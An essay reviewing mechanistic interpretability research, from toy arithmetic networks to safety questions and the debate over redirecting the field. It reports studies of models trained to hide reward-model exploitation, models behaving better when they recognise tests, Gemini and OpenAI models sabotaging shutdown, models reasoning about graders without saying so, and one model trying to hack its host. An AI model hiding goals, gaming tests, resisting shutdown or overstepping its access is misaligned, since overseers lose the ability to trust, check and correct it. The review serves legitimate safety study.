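Reuse has paid off most clearly for networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can try every possible input. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock. With 113 hours on the clock, 100 + 20 is 7. Nanda and others reported in early 2023 that a small transformer learned to do this with trigonometry. It represents each number *a* as the cosine and sine of an angle ω*a*, where ω is a multiple of 2π/113, and combines two numbers by adding their angles. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score proportional to

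cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the cosine is then 1. The network uses several values of ω at once, and their waves all peak only at the right answer.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended this to other groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two. Their main example was the 120 ways of reordering five items, where combining two means doing one after the other. They proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer. Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. Two of the patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits, and discarding the rest improved the network's predictions.

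In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that detect simple facts about the result, such as whether item 1 is in position 5. With five items there are 25 such facts, enough to identify any reordering. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers, and argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well.

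They also ran an experiment on which the two accounts differed. The network's neurons turn negative values into zero, which loses information. When the team made the neurons drop the minus sign instead, the network's error fell. That makes sense if a neuron only has to signal whether its inputs cancel out, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. The exchange seems to have been friendly, as the acknowledgements thank Bilal Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling the team "to not hold back".

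A third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), then found that both accounts were incomplete. According to their paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, each earlier team had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained precisely how the neurons work together. In the new account, the network learns a set of points, and each reordering of the items rearranges those points among themselves. With five items, these can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A neuron that follows this pattern has the properties that both earlier teams had seen.

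The team compared the explanations by turning each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A correct explanation should make this possible. They trained 100 networks on the five-item task. Trying every input took 2.2 seconds per network, while the program based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. The program based on the account by Stander and colleagues guaranteed nothing for any of them. This doesn't refute that account, because the program may have relied on overly pessimistic assumptions about details the account didn't specify.

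Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander's team had used as evidence, this time on a network they knew did not fit Stander's explanation. The results pointed in the same direction as before. So an explanation can pass the kind of test researchers routinely apply to circuits and still be wrong.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one general procedure underlies the differing accounts of how networks do modular addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) cites nine studies of the task, calls it a standard testbed, and says that researchers have done relatively little to compare what different networks learn.

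Without a shared test case, the first explanation might have remained accepted. Because they had one, later teams could train many networks of the same kind, disagree about the same neurons and settle part of the disagreement by calculation. Even so, three teams needed about 20 months to explain half of a set of networks with one hidden layer, on a task that mathematicians understand completely. The explanations of GPT-2 have had far less scrutiny, and no one can check them by running every possible sentence.

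### The argument over toy problems

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, set two small challenges for interpretability researchers and then argued that future ones should be more realistic. As part of a wider critique of the field, he says that mechanistic interpretability has been relatively unproductive, partly because of toy problems, hand-picked models and tasks, and methods that don't scale.

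One reader replied that toy problems are open to more people, require less investment and let researchers work on one difficulty at a time. New methods usually perform badly at first, so nobody would pay for a large trial. Researchers could use a set of standard toy problems to find which methods deserve further work, then discard any that later failed on larger models.

The results in *MIB* allow a rough test of this idea. Someone who used IOI in GPT-2 small to screen the methods in the table would have been right to keep attribution patching with integrated gradients and to drop information flow routes, which did worse than random choice on Gemma and Llama. But they would also have kept the method that patches every connection, which did badly on Qwen. And they would probably have dropped a version of attribution patching that uses average activations, which scored 0.29 on GPT-2 but 0.04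 on Llama (lower is better). So the toy problem is a useful filter, but it can pass methods that do badly on other models and reject methods that do well.

There is less evidence on whether conclusions about a particular circuit carry over to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name. Chughtai and colleagues trained far simpler networks, which all seemed to use the same general algorithm but differed in the details from one training run to the next. The team concluded that studying a single network is not enough. This evidence suggests that a researcher who knows the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small would know roughly what to look for in Llama, but would still have to find the circuit again.

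Networks constructed to have known answers may also make methods look more reliable than they are. In the October 2026 study, choosing by faithfulness gave the worse of two automatically discovered circuits in 8.7% of pairs from the constructed networks and 18.0% of pairs from ordinary language models. The tasks differed as well as the models, so either or both could explain the gap.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Most of these neurons respond to a recognisable idea, such as planning or a loud noise, so researchers can check whether a method recovers those ideas. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's prediction. The model handles real sentences, so it is closer to an ordinary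 language model than one trained on modular addition is. But its designers forced it to be easy to interpret, and a method that works on it might still fail on a model trained only to perform well.

The reader who defended toy problems wanted them alongside realistic ones, so the disagreement with Casper is mainly about whether researchers move on from toy problems. Casper has a point, since researchers in 2026 still cited recovery of the 2022 IOI circuit as evidence that their new methods were good. *MIB* makes moving on easier by supplying larger models and less familiar tasks, and it has a private test set with names entrants have not seen. But the tasks will become familiar as people compete on them, so its maintainers will need to keep adding new ones.

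## Safety questions that the shared tools serve poorly

IOI has short prompts, a right answer and a published circuit. Many safety questions have none of these, which might lead researchers to neglect them. Questions can also go unstudied because outsiders cannot access the right model, the experiments cost too much, or people disagree about what they are looking for, and a better library would not solve any of these problems.

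*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worked on interpretability aimed directly at safety problems.

### Finding a goal that a model hides

A model with a hidden goal might behave well in every test and pursue the goal later. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an auditor does not know the goal in advance and has no examples of it. The auditor therefore cannot train a probe to detect it. In an ordinary model, nobody even knows whether there is a hidden goal.

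In 2025 Sam Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal to test whether investigators could find it. They trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

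People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes AI agents playing it instead. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. The team had also used this game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

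*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that outsiders could study a version of it. The team first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, and finally to deny doing so. The model also exploited biases that the team had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

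The replica's biases were harder to expose than the original's. Asking Anthropic's model to continue a text about "the assistant" had revealed the biases in 11.4% of samples, but this almost never worked on the replica. The team had more success with a ready-made SAE from Goodfire, in which one feature became active at the words where the model exploited a bias. In the unmodified Llama, though, the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical text. Nobody played the auditing game with the replica, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised the feature as a clue.

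One model with one goal is a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and faked solutions to programming problems. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

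| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answers, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

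In text completion, the model continues a plain text instead of replying as an assistant, which can get around its training not to confess. None of the three best tools used the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confessing.

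SAEs added little overall, but they did help with one group of models biased against AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Even there, two of the prompt-only tools reached 15. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE features pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have followed this up.

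Scoring can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which introduces a shared test called AObench, found that some activation oracles answer "No" to almost every question. On one task an oracle was right only half the time, no better than guessing, but its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" separated the cases fairly well (AUROC 0.83).

Other researchers began using *AuditBench* within months. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on that makes models report what they have learned. With it, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. *WaXup* (2026) tested another self-reporting method in November on the benchmark's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3 14B. A public collection by auditing-agents on Hugging Face holds 154 models of this kind.

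The test cases have already needed correction. In November 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models before using them. A model passed if it showed its supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3 14B. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found no hidden behaviour in one of the other six might have been right.

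Hidden behaviours are therefore no longer a neglected topic, and outsiders have models and tools for studying them. But success on these models may not carry over to a goal that arose by accident. Researchers planted each behaviour with narrow extra training, which may leave obvious traces, and some, such as flattery, are habits rather than goals. Audits inside companies have a similar limitation. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an agent at Anthropic identified three sabotaging models and did not flag two harmless ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

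### A model that recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is. One of Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 100 prompts that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files while nobody was logging the system. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but it said in more than 80% of cases that the situation looked like a test. Apollo Research, which also tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025).

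Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment on 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the idea of a test. Four were differences in activations between paired prompts, such as one describing an assistant undergoing testing and another describing an assistant having a conversation. The other ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The researchers subtracted one direction at a time at every token, and set the strength by trial and error so that it changed the model's behaviour without making its answers incoherent.

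| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaviour, unchanged | Misbehaviour, direction subtracted | Misbehaviour, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts with temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 prompts about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The 8–9% figure is the highest for any of the 14 directions, and most gave 0–5%. It shows that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Subtracting ten random SAE features of the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

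Other explanations are harder to exclude. Subtracting a direction might have weakened the model's reasoning, or removed some of its ethical inclinations along with its suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic thinks the second is less likely, because the pairs of prompts do not mention good or bad conduct. The researchers also subtracted the same directions from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which then misbehaved more than the final model did. They concluded that the model's conduct had also improved during training for reasons other than recognising tests.

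Subtracting a direction is one of the simplest methods in interpretability, and public software libraries support it. Anthropic's researchers could use it on Sonnet 4.5 because they had the model's parameters. Outsiders can still test how closed models behave. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use.

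Anthropic has continued to study the problem. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing these directions modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

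Two studies in the summer of 2026 looked for the same ability in open-weight models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction that distinguished test prompts from ordinary chats fairly well. But the models rarely mentioned a test, and the strength of the signal on a prompt barely predicted whether they would. Pushing activations towards the test side made models mention tests more often, but the team tried this on only four of the six models because of limited computing power.

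Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, but concentrated their detailed study of internals on Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They explain that this work needed models with compatible SAEs, which Gemma Scope provided. The available SAEs thus helped determine which models a safety study examined. The 1B model was a poor subject, because models with 2 billion parameters or fewer could hardly tell test transcripts from real ones. Google DeepMind's SAEs also cover Gemma 3 27B, so their availability explains the choice of model family better than the choice of size.

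The study also shows that "evaluation awareness" is hard to define. Nayan and colleagues measured recognition of tests in several ways, and only one of the 15 correlations they checked between their measures was statistically significant. Some models had mainly learned what a benchmark question looks like. When the format no longer indicated which prompts were tests, Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. Someone building a tool to detect evaluation awareness would first have to decide which of these abilities it should detect.

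Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated tester real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how closely the tests resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, without any interpretability method.

### A model that resists being shut down

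A model that sabotages its own shutdown might be trying to survive, or it might have misunderstood its instructions. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported that several models sabotaged their shutdown while working through maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied resistance to shutdown in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 1,000 runs of a similar set-up, Gemini complied immediately only 7% of the time, by a strict measure that counted even an attempt to submit its answers early as a failure. When the team told Gemini beforehand that it must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress.

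The team therefore changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when the team added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, or when the shutdown came after it had finished the maths. The clearer instructions worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini too. The team had found a possible explanation by reading the reasoning and tested it by changing the prompt, without examining any activations.

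In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade's clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not always end it. Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and also found that behaviour depended heavily on the wording. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts and confirmed they worked less well than its own. It did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but concluded that this set-up was too sensitive to wording to measure one.

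One commenter thought the team had missed the point, because a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, and clear instructions might override that reasoning without removing it. A team member answered that wanting to finish one assigned task is different from a general drive to survive, and that the experiment gave no real evidence of such a drive. The two agreed on much of what Gemini had done but disagreed about what would count as a worrying form of self-preservation, which even a tool that read the model's activations perfectly would not settle.

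### Long reasoning and reinforcement learning

The shutdown study depended on Gemini writing out the relevant reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that monitoring such text misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned about being graded and did not always say so. This matters because developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, so a model could learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task.

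Most circuit methods are limited to a single token, and outside researchers often lack the software to train a model by reinforcement learning. When Sheshadri and colleagues built the hidden-goal replica, they replaced the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's recipe with a simpler method because reinforcement learning "can require complex infrastructure with limited open-source support". This is unusually direct evidence that a gap in public software changed a safety experiment.

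Better software would not give outsiders the records of how a frontier model was trained. For example, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on training transcripts in which the model showed signs of recognising a grader without saying so. Anthropic could write that section because it had the transcripts.

Outsiders can compare published models from before and after reasoning training, as Heidari and colleagues did with Ai2's Olmo 3. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that hinted that it was being tested rose from 3.8% to 6.1%, while the internal direction for tests hardly changed. Nayan and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode in Qwen3 models made no reliable difference to how well they recognised tests. Both studies cover only test recognition, and neither traces how a model works through a long problem, which is the gap DeepMind had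 noted in its list.

### How mechanisms form during training

If researchers could detect a harmful mechanism while it was forming, developers might be able to change the training before the mechanism became established. This requires checkpoints from throughout training, which Pythia and Olmo provide. Heidari and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model already distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones to some extent. The distinction became clearer after training on example answers and then stayed about the same. A study of the finished model alone could not have shown when the distinction developed.

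Anthropic made a similar comparison with snapshots of Sonnet 4.5. It chose four of the SAE features in its experiment because they had become more active on tests of misbehaviour as training went on.

The topic has its own research literature. Barez and colleagues give it a chapter, with sections on forecasting a model's behaviour and on intervening during training. The main obstacles are access and compute. Developers of closed models do not publish checkpoints, and libraries can load only checkpoints that have been saved and released. An outsider who wants to test whether a change in training prevents a mechanism from forming has to train the model again, perhaps several times. This takes little compute for a network that adds numbers but far more for a large language model.

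### From small models to frontier models

Because much of the research uses small models, its value for safety depends partly on whether the findings hold for frontier models. To check, researchers could repeat an experiment on models of increasing size and then on a frontier model. Outsiders can do much of this on open-weight models, with NDIF hosting the large ones, but only the developer of a closed model can run the experiment on it.

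Work on whether models recognise tests suggests that methods carry over between models better than exact results do. Directions taken from pairs of prompts influenced how much both Olmo 3 and Sonnet 4.5 talked about tests. But the size of the effect varied even within the Olmo family. On a 0-to-3 scale for signs of awareness, Heidari and colleagues could raise the average by about 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter model but by only about 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

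Researchers also cannot simply extend a trend from small models to large ones. Across the 37 models that Nayan and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of about 0.07 in AUROC for recognising tests. On that trend, a model 100 times as large would gain about 0.14, but training a model to follow instructions added as much as 0.17 without any change in size. A prediction for a frontier model would therefore have to account for its training, which outsiders usually know little about.

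### What each question lacks

| Question | What outsiders already have | What is mainly missing | Would a better library help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals | A public replica, *AuditBench* and several auditing tools | Test models whose goals arose naturally | Somewhat, if agents could use its results more easily |
| Recognising tests | Probes, steering and open-weight models | Access to frontier models, and an agreed definition | Little |
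| Resisting shutdown | Prompts and written reasoning | An agreed definition of self-preservation | Hardly at all |
| Long reasoning and reinforcement learning | Some open reasoning models and checkpoints | Methods for long texts, training software and frontier training records | Yes, for the methods and software |
| Mechanisms forming in training | Pythia and Olmo checkpoints | Frontier checkpoints and money for retraining | Little |
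| Small to frontier models | Open-weight models of many sizes and NDIF | Access to frontier models | Only for large open-weight models |

These judgements are approximate, and several questions have more than one obstacle. Anthropic's own work offers a way to check them, because its researchers have the parameters, the training records and far more computing power than most outsiders. They could run the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 but could not say exactly what they had subtracted, so access alone would not let outsiders answer that question either.

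Reinforcement learning is the best candidate for new public software. A library could run the training on open-weight models and save activations and checkpoints during training. Outside researchers could then plant a goal in a model, as Anthropic did, and watch the model learn it. They would still have to pay for the training, but they wouldn't have to build the training system.

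## Whether the field should be redirected, and by whom

Anyone who builds a public library for reinforcement learning is betting that outsiders should spend less time studying how GPT-2 completes sentences and more time studying how goals form during training. Researchers have argued since at least 2023 about whether the field makes such bets badly. Most of the early critics had not helped make the field's best-known tools, but Neel Nanda, who made several of them, accepted much of their case in December 2025.

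### Casper on easy problems

Stephen Casper's 2023 critique covered the IOI study, the work on modular addition and several studies of image models. He thought researchers who did interpretability for AI safety had settled on fewer problems than interpretability researchers in general. By his account, their papers didn't explain why they had picked a task, and none of the tasks seemed especially relevant to safety. Readers therefore couldn't rule out that a team had tried several tasks and written up the one that worked.

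He also thought the tasks were too easy. A person can write down a rule for completing the sentence about John and Mary, so they have a good idea of what to look for in the model. But people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program. Casper expected that when advanced systems failed in high-stakes settings, the causes would be much harder to guess.

Hand-picked examples were another complaint. A well-known 2017 paper on image classifiers showed computer-generated pictures designed to activate particular neurons, and many were easy to recognise as things like cats or foxes. Casper looked at random pictures of this kind from a public collection and found them much less clear. In a 2020 experiment, people predicted neurons' responses better from ordinary images that activated the neurons than from generated ones.

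One reader replied that generated pictures can show what a neuron responds to when ordinary images leave it ambiguous, and Casper agreed. Another pointed out that in many sciences, solving toy problems has led to theories that later solved real ones. Casper accepted that too, but said that after six years of work on circuits he saw no clear trend towards tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He wanted exploratory work to continue without taking up most of the field's effort.

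He would have prioritised only one kind of mechanistic work, automating the search for hypotheses about what a network is doing. That advice has proved sound, since AI agents now carry out whole audits.

### Whether the results justify the attention

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that the mechanistic programme can succeed at all. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. He and Laura Hiscott compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. The model's parameters take up terabytes, but an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, so it must leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks arise.

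Hendrycks and Hiscott go through five techniques that raised hopes and then disappointed. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". They say the field's funding and attention should depend on this record, not mainly on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

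The argument from complexity is a strong objection to certifying that a model will never deceive its users, but a weaker objection to explaining why a model did one particular thing, because that explanation can leave out nearly everything else in the model. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand.

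The argument from the record also has problems. Hendrycks and Hiscott begin by saying that Google DeepMind had made mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, but it had done so only for SAEs. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons. In practice, this approach is hard to separate from what mechanistic researchers do. Anthropic, for example, used a method of this kind when it subtracted directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make the model less aware of tests. A supporter of Hendrycks could count that as a success for representation engineering, while a supporter of mechanistic interpretability could cite it as evidence that the field has produced some useful results.

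Christopher Potts of Stanford would rather judge interpretability one claim at a time than accept or dismiss the whole field. He has seen researchers write off neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning, only for each to become central to AI. These examples justify some caution about dismissing a field, but all three fields recovered. A fair test would also count dismissed fields that never came to anything.

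Potts is persuasive partly because he concedes so much. In August 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story for interpretability in AI safety. His example was GPT-4o, which had begun to flatter its users excessively. OpenAI noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody studied the model's circuits or activations to do this. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and would fund interpretability for when such tests began to fail.

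Within months he had a candidate for his success story, when Sonnet 4.5 recognised Anthropic's tests and the company used interpretability to investigate. A later case shows why it helps to assess claims about understanding a model separately from claims about changing its behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field's methods, describes how Anthropic used an SAE to study Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. The SAE showed that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. But when the researchers took the obvious step of suppressing these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to hold itself back.

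### DeepMind's proposal

Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind ask researchers to choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, which they call a North Star. Researchers can't test progress toward that goal on systems that don't exist yet, so they also choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. The team suggests checking a proxy by imagining success at it. If that success wouldn't convince researchers that they were closer to the goal, they need a different proxy.

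In one of the team's examples, the goal is to stop models from acting differently during tests, and the proxy is to suppress a current model's awareness of being tested. The researcher first tries prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. Inventing a new method is worthwhile only if these fail. When the team studied why Gemini resisted being shut down, reading the reasoning and rewriting the prompt were enough.

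People without a goal in mind can still explore, but the team advises them to start in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future systems in important ways. GPT-2 small, toy models and models built to misbehave don't qualify. The team thinks these are so unlike frontier models that a researcher may end up studying quirks that appear nowhere else. It still thinks excellent projects on them are possible if the researcher makes a better case than usual for the goal and the proxy. Three years earlier, a beginner could have started most of the problems on Nanda's own list with a small model in a notebook.

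Nanda changed his mind partly because models improved. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after publishing the strategy, he said that a year earlier nobody could have properly studied a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers who wanted to work on such problems in 2022 had little choice but to prepare by studying something simpler.

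The team also answers several objections. One is that it prefers quick wins to breakthroughs. It replies that undirected science may well produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it, though team members disagree about how much of the field. The team denies that Google pushed it to prove its usefulness. It answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up, since it has dropped the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks, but it believes it now has a better chance of making advanced AI go well.

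### Exploring first and testing last

The best example Nanda's team gives, the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, came from people who work differently. Jack Lindsey leads a group of five at Anthropic that worked on it. As Nanda's team describes it, the group takes an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries features, probes and steering until it understands what is happening. It can often then use the insight for a practical task. Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of concentrating on them too much.

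Nanda's team admires this work and attributes much of its success to good judgement and to working on important, neglected behaviour in frontier models. It therefore thinks Lindsey's group can safely relax the rules about curiosity but most readers can't. This is plausible, because a beginner who explores a small model for six months has neither advantage. But it also means the Sonnet 4.5 experiment is better evidence for studying frontier models with simple methods than for choosing a proxy task at the start. An outsider can copy the simple methods but can't access Claude's parameters.

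### The defence of curiosity

A commenter who works on theories of agency objected to the style of reasoning behind the strategy, because he suspected that people who keep asking how their work will have an impact steer themselves away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, least of all before they had them. He also worried that a generation of safety researchers had stopped trying to solve the central problem and now aimed for small improvements. He later clarified that this second complaint was mostly about other parts of AI safety, and that he considered DeepMind's approach more principled.

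Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks small improvements could be enough should usually prefer them. A third pointed out that researchers' curiosity also drove the development of AI, and so helped create the danger. The critic answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that the field had set that goal aside when it turned to scaling up neural networks and improving measurable scores.

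*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with the story of Galileo's telescope. In 1609 Galileo improved a Dutch spyglass and showed Venice's senators how to spot ships long before they were visible to the naked eye. The senators doubled his salary. He then turned the telescope from this practical use to the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks interpretability researchers have a similar opportunity, because AI is the first mind-like thing other than a brain that people can take apart, and they can use it to study what thinking is.

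A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, since he had long been interested in whether the Earth moved. Bau agreed and revised his text. The revised story is closer to DeepMind's position because Galileo had a large question in mind and an observation that could help answer it. He would have struggled to meet DeepMind's other requirement, a practical goal connected to the observation.

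Bau defends science, but basic science is only one of three parts of his laboratory's work. The other two are detecting deception and helping people learn from AI. He considers helping people learn from AI the most important and the most neglected of the three, and it gets little attention in DeepMind's strategy and in most of the replies to it.

Others still defend the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writes that reports of its death "have been greatly exaggerated" and cites his team's progress at OpenAI in finding simpler circuits that are still faithful to the model. He argues that a mechanistic account can show which explanation is right when external evidence fits several. One commenter doubts that anyone could hold enough detail in mind to understand a whole model, and notes that parts of a network often compensate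 when a researcher removes others, as in the IOI circuit. The commenter still wants ambitious work to continue, because it might produce new kinds of tools and apply better to future AI systems that differ from today's.

### When the proxy becomes the target

Researchers who compete on a proxy task may get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly reasons that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss every careful deception. The team advises researchers to look regularly for ways their proxy could diverge from their goal, and to change the proxy if it does.

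This is good advice, but it relies on the people who have put the most work into a proxy to notice that it has failed. DeepMind's own team spent months on the reconstruction scores of SAEs, which illustrates the risk. It might be safer for one group to develop a method on a public task and another to test it on a different task with the same goal. If scores kept rising on the first task but stayed flat on the second, the proxy would probably have stopped working.

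In May 2026, Yogesh raised a different problem in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. He imagines two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving some measure of safety. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and a researcher who does it for practical ends must still get better results than people who only write prompts. Yogesh expects the methods that score well to survive, whether or not anyone learns anything from them. He cites natural language autoencoders, whose developers warn that a description of an activation may include things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation produced the description.

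Nanda's team partly answers this by saying that a proxy task can itself test understanding. A researcher who thinks they know how a model works can predict what a change will do to it, then make the change and check. Finding a model's hidden goal is a larger test of the same kind. This answers Yogesh only if people also give credit for a correct prediction when it doesn't beat any practical baseline, and reviewers may find such a prediction harder to appreciate than a better score.

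In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant suggests a more lenient rule that would suit many people on both sides. Research doesn't need a careful plan for its impact, the participant says, but it should have either a task on which people can see it improving or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. A study of GPT-2 small could pass this test by making such an argument, but not if its only justification for using the model was that the code already existed.

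### What the disagreement depends on

Whether to redirect the field depends largely on how soon dangerous systems might arrive. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of producing something worth 1 before then. Another has a 10% chance of producing something worth 20, but it takes eight years and is worthless if dangerous systems arrive first. The first project has an expected value of 0.5. The second has an expected value of 2 multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time, so it is the better choice only if that chance is above 25%. Two people who put that chance at 40% and 10% will choose different projects even if they agree about everything else.

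Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that understanding what models are thinking is "of overriding importance". According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, in April 2025 he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Anyone who expects dangerous systems before 2030 can't count on having such a tool in time. AI agents may speed up the research, but they may also make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

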